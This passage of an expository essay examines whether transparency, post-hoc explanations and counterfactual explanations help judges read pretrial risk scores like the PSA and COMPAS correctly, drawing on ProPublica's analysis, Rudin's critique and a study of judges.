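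One weakness of giving judges a list of inputs is that they have to notice what isn't on it. A judge who already expects the score to reflect the present crime, such as a robbery, may read "history of violence" as including it. A list without weights can also mislead her about how much each fact counts, as Stevenson and Slobogin feared with age.

Weights solve that problem, but they give the reader more to take in and don't show how much a missing fact matters.

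The most direct way to correct the omission error is to tell judges which facts the model leaves out. But a model leaves out countless facts, so someone has to choose which ones to mention, and judges will probably take the list as a hint that those facts matter. To avoid misleading them, the statement would have to include a number, such as how often people with the same score were re-arrested when the charge was violent and when it wasn't. None of the three studies tried such a statement.

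### What professionals do with the information

The people in these experiments were mostly members of the public who were paid a few dollars. Professionals have more practice, but some evidence suggests they have the same difficulties. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues knew what information their AI had used, but its help still didn't make them significantly more accurate. They all received the same instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have done worse without those instructions.

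In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with advice from an AI. Some of the advice came with an explanation, which is not the same as showing the model's rules. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. As with the apartments, making the machine's answer easier to understand didn't make people better at spotting when it was wrong.

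### A public formula that judges misread

All of these experiments gave people the information and made sure they had a chance to read it, which courts often don't do. The PSA has the transparency that Rudin asks for, yet one judge who used it apparently took "new criminal activity" to mean the present charge. Many judges in Virginia say they know little about their state's instrument, which is also public.

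These cases show that publishing a formula is not enough to make a judge look at it. They don't refute Rudin's claim, which is about what a judge could see in a transparent model. The rules would have to be on the report itself, or in training that judges attend and remember, and be short enough to read during a hearing that may last only a few minutes.

An accurate notice for the PSA would need a separate line about the present charge printed next to each of the four results, because the charge affects the two scores, the violence flag and the recommendation differently.

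## Do explanations of single predictions correct the mistake?

A risk report could explain each score instead of printing the whole formula. A line under the score might read "high mainly because of age, a pending charge and a missed hearing", much as Stevenson and Slobogin propose. An officer can work out that line from the table of points when the formula is public. If the formula is secret or too complicated to follow, researchers need a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's predictions produced afterwards with a separate method.

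The three CORELS rules are the model itself, so a judge who follows them always gets the model's prediction. A post-hoc explanation, however, usually comes from a second, simpler model that researchers fit to the first model's results. Rudin argues that the second model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the judge can't tell which ones.

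Rudin concludes that a judge then can't trust the explanations or the model behind them. That goes rather far, because people can use a rough summary sensibly if they know it is rough. It is harder to answer her other point, that an explanation can match nearly all of a model's results and still include facts the model never used.

### The right result for the wrong reason

Take again the invented court with 2,000 defendants and a formula that uses only a person's record. Someone who can see the scores and the charges, but not the formula, might explain a high score with the rule "high if the charge is a felony":

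| Defendants | Number | Formula (record only) | Explanation (charge only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record, felony charge | 750 | High | High |
| Long record, misdemeanour charge | 250 | High | Low |
| Clean record, felony charge | 150 | Low | High |
| Clean record, misdemeanour charge | 850 | Low | Low |

The explanation agrees with the formula for 1,600 of the 2,000 people, or 80%, although the formula ignores the charge. If nearly everyone with a long record faced a felony charge and hardly anyone else did, the agreement would approach 100%. A judge who reads that a man's score is high because of his felony charge will think the score has already counted the charge, so the explanation causes the omission error. She would see no sign of the error among the 750 people in the first row, because the explanation gives the right result for them. It fails for people with a clean record and a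 serious charge, which is when she most needs to know whether the score counted the charge.

A paragraph written by a language model would have the same problem if the model had the score and the case file but not the formula. The model could only guess which facts in the file had produced the score.

Rudin suggests that researchers call such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A judge who reads that people charged with felonies tend to have high scores is less likely to conclude that the felony charge raised the defendant's score, though nobody seems to have tested this wording on judges.

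### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

Rudin's main example is an investigation of COMPAS that ProPublica published in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters studied 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula for odds, to predict whether each person's general recidivism score was medium or high rather than low. The second column of this table converts their published results into the number by which each fact multiplies those odds:

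| Fact in ProPublica's model | Multiplies the odds by | Is it an input to the COMPAS general scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, compared with 25 to 45 | 3.7 | Yes, as age |
| Over 45, compared with 25 to 45 | 0.26 | Yes, as age |
| Each prior offence | 1.3 | Yes, as past arrests |
| Black, compared with white | 1.6 | Not on the questionnaire |
| Female | 1.2 | Unclear |
| Charged with a misdemeanour and not a felony | 0.73 | Not among the inputs the company lists |
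| Arrested again within the next two years | 2.0 | No, because it had not happened yet |

The last row supports Rudin's argument better than her discussion of race does. In this model, being arrested again later doubles the odds of a high score, yet nobody could have entered a future arrest into the software. The association appears because people who get arrested again tend to have other characteristics that raise the score. The misdemeanour row could also mislead a judge. If she took the regression for a description of COMPAS, she would conclude that being charged with a felony, the more serious kind of crime, raises the score. But in an early draft of their work on COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues point to a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes and got the lowest possible score.

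ProPublica included later arrests so that it could compare Black and white defendants who were alike in age, sex, record and later behaviour. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high general score and 77% more likely to get a medium or high violence score.

The 45% figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. The model gives him a chance of about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black, which is 45% higher. With five prior offences, the chances are about 45% and 57%, so the Black man's chance is only 26% higher.

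Rudin says that ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, but what ProPublica wrote is less clear. Its main article says that a statistical test "isolated the effect of race", which a reader could easily take to mean that the formula uses race. But ProPublica also told its readers that race is not one of the 137 questions. A more careful reading is that ProPublica found a gap between Black and white defendants that the facts in its model didn't explain, and left the cause open.

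### Three age groups or a curve

Rudin and colleagues think that much of this gap comes from the way ProPublica handled age. To find out how COMPAS uses age, they looked for defendants with no known record whose first arrest was at their present age. Nothing else should raise these defendants' scores, so they should have the lowest raw score possible for their age. If the equation in Northpointe's guide were literally true, their scores would fall along a straight line as age rises.

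Instead, they fell along a curve. The researchers estimate that each extra year lowers the raw violence score by about 0.2 points up to age 21, but by less than 0.03 points after 47. On their curve, the score drops by about 0.9 points between 18 and 24, nearly as much as it does between 25 and 45. ProPublica's model treats everyone under 25 as the same age. If the Black defendants in that group were younger on average than the white ones, their scores would be higher because of their age, but the difference would appear in the model as an effect of race.

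The researchers then subtracted the age curve from each score and found that race hardly helped to predict what was left. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of their simplest model from 0.573 to 0.562 points. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after allowing for age and criminal history.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the improvement in accuracy can be small even when the gap between the groups is noticeable. If the defendants were half Black and half white, an average difference of about 0.2 points between the groups would produce this improvement. On the researchers' curve for the general score, that is about the same as the difference between ages 20 and 24.

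They also found little effect of criminal history, which the company lists as an input. The researchers suggested that their data might be incomplete or that officers might calculate the scores inconsistently. Northpointe replied, in a passage that Rudin and colleagues quote in their response, that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern. If their method could miss an input that the company says it uses, finding no strong effect of race is only moderate evidence that there isn't one.

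### What outsiders still do not know

Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis from the start and defended the accuracy of its product. It told the reporters the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count, but not the calculations. It later defended the guide as an informal description. That is compatible with a formula that uses a curve for age, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve or the weight of anything else.

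The missing information could explain the whole disagreement. Neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues had the answers about work, education and drug use, which Rudin and colleagues expected to be closely related to race. If Black defendants in Broward County were more often out of work, for example, they would get higher scores even from a formula that didn't use race, and a regression without employment would attribute some of that difference to race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that no one outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

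A judge would need to know which account is right before adjusting a score. Suppose she concludes from ProPublica's model that being Black raises the score, so she lowers her estimate for every Black defendant. If the real cause is unemployment, she wrongly lowers her estimate for a Black man with a steady job and leaves it unchanged for a white man whose unemployment raised his score.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) makes five criticisms of ProPublica's analysis, none of which is that the regression named the wrong inputs. Rudin nevertheless cites the paper, and thinks that criminologists may have identified this error as the analysis's main flaw. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp object, for instance, that ProPublica tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although the company had developed them for people on probation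 or parole, and that a difference in average scores doesn't prove bias. They also found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants labelled low risk were arrested again, compared with 73% and 75% of those labelled high risk. These figures show that a label meant roughly the same thing for both groups, but not which inputs the formula used.

Data journalists, computer scientists and criminologists all studied the same defendants, and the journalists and computer scientists disagreed about whether race affected the scores after controlling for age and criminal record. A judge with a few minutes and a bar chart can't be expected to resolve the question.

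Experts can misunderstand even a public model. ProPublica published its code and the age groups it used, yet Rudin and colleagues wrote in their early draft that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. In the final version, they correctly wrote that it used three age groups.

### Changing one fact at a time

A *counterfactual explanation* shows the user which small change in the inputs would have changed the model's result. An example is "With one fewer missed hearing, the recommendation would have been release without conditions." Researchers can produce such an explanation by running the real model again with a different input, so it can avoid relying on a false imitation of the model.

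In mathematical terms, the method starts with the defendant's actual facts, *x*, and looks for a changed set of facts, *x′*:

*choose x′ to make d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) = y′*

Here *f* is the model, *y′* is the different result, and *d* measures how far the changed facts are from the real ones. The answer is the smallest change that produces the different result.

Yacoby and colleagues built such explanations for the PSA and a decision-making framework similar to New Jersey's. They based their invented defendants on 500 real cases from a county in Iowa. Since the PSA has only nine risk factors, a computer could try every combination of them. The researchers kept the combinations that differed from the defendant's record by a single change, made sense as a whole, and led to a different recommendation, on a scale from A, the least restrictive, to F. For one defendant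 with a recommendation of A, the explanation showed that another missed hearing would have changed it to B, and a pending charge would have changed it to C.

These statements were true of the model, but they could not directly correct the mistake about seriousness. The list contained only changes that affected the prediction, so it could not include a fact that the formula does not use. A judge would have to notice that the seriousness of the current charge was missing, just as she would with a plain list of inputs.

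### The judges who took the changes for real

The eight judges in the study used the PSA in their own courts, so only the counterfactuals were new to them. Four judges from a state in the Mountain region took part in the first round, and four from a south-western state took part in the second. After each judge made a first decision on a case, the researchers showed the counterfactuals and asked whether the judge wanted to change that decision.

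In the first round, the researchers explained what a counterfactual was and asked a few questions to check that the judges understood. They didn't suggest how to use one, because they wanted to see what the judges would do unprompted. The judges still mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. Several revised their decisions based on them, and were puzzled when one box listed changes that would make the recommendation stricter and another listed changes that would make it more lenient. One judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

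For the second round, the researchers gave a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. A judge who thought age unimportant, for instance, could see how the recommendation for a 22-year-old would change if the person were 23, and adjust for it. When asked to explain the counterfactuals back to the researchers, nearly all the judges explained them well. But when these judges reached the actual cases, they made the same mistake as the first four.

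Hypothetical pending charges bothered the judges most. One said, "I would want to know what the actual pending charge was." The PSA adds the same points for any pending charge, whether it is for shoplifting or murder. The judge could have learned this about the formula, but mistook the hypothetical charge for a real one and asked about the defendant instead.

Once the researchers made clear that the changes were imaginary, the judges went back to their original decisions. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked. Another said the exercise would leave them "more firmly convinced I was right". In the end, the explanations changed no decisions in either round.

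A judge who made the initial mistake in a real court might detain someone because of a conviction that existed only in a counterfactual. Yacoby and colleagues note that this would probably violate the person's right to due process.

One judge did see a use for the explanations. If a single change moved the recommendation several steps, the judge said, "It would give me some pause about the underlying math", and the judge would then have reason to ask how the PSA worked. The judge also imagined a defendant who had missed a hearing more than two years ago but had since been through treatment and turned his life around. If the counterfactual showed that the missed hearing had made the recommendation stricter, the judge could allow for his progress since then. This would be a sound way to combine outside information with the model, because the judge would know how much the missed hearing had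 affected the recommendation. The judge thought this would work better in a hearing, where lawyers can supply such information, than on paper.

### Was it their legal training?

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the judges struggled because of their legal training rather than a lack of statistical training. Lawyers often reason about things that didn't happen, such as whether the victim in a negligence case would still have been hurt if the defendant had been more careful. That hypothetical changes what the defendant did in the case at hand, whereas the counterfactuals changed a criminal record that nobody could alter by the time of the arrest. On this account, the judges first assumed that the changes must be real, then dismissed them as irrelevant to the person in front of them.

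One of the researchers' examples fits this explanation less well. In a discrimination case, a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about an employee of a different race or gender. The court imagines changing a fact about the employee to learn how the manager decides, which is how the researchers wanted the judges to use the counterfactuals. Judges may therefore be able to reason this way if someone points out the similarity. The study had no comparison group without legal training, so it can't show whether people without that training would have understood the explanations better.

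The way the researchers asked the question may also have misled the judges. If judges have just made a decision and are then shown a different record and asked whether to reconsider, they could reasonably assume that the record has changed. Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge that a different layout or longer training might have produced other results.

The judges may have had no good reason to change their decisions. The explanations contained no new information about the defendant, and several judges said they paid little attention to the scores. Such a judge would have no reason to decide differently after learning that a recommendation is sensitive to one missed hearing. The researchers recorded whether decisions changed, but not whether the explanations gave judges a more accurate idea of what the PSA uses.

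The study was also small, with about 35 decisions in all, and nobody's liberty was at stake. The judges' consistent reactions are good evidence that judges can misread this kind of explanation even after training, but they don't show how common the misreading is among judges in general or whether judges would ignore other kinds of explanation.

### Explanations that people trust too much

An explanation that judges ignore does little harm, but in other experiments explanations have persuaded people too easily. Yacoby and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's advice even when the advice was wrong, including one of clinicians choosing antidepressants. They also cite an experiment on detecting deception, by Lai and Tan (2019), as evidence that explanations can increase trust even when they don't accurately represent how the algorithm works.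 A false explanation of a risk score could therefore mislead a judge about which inputs the score uses and also make her more confident in it.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges put their own questions to the model instead of giving them a ready-made list of counterfactuals. A judge could then ask what would happen if the charge were shoplifting instead of armed robbery. With the PSA, she would see the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores stay the same while the points towards the violence flag fell. She would learn that the two scores ignore the charge, which the list could not show her. But the tool would have to display the scores separately from the recommendation. Otherwise, a New Jersey judge who replaced a murder charge with shoplifting could see the recommendation change and conclude that the scores had counted the murder charge.
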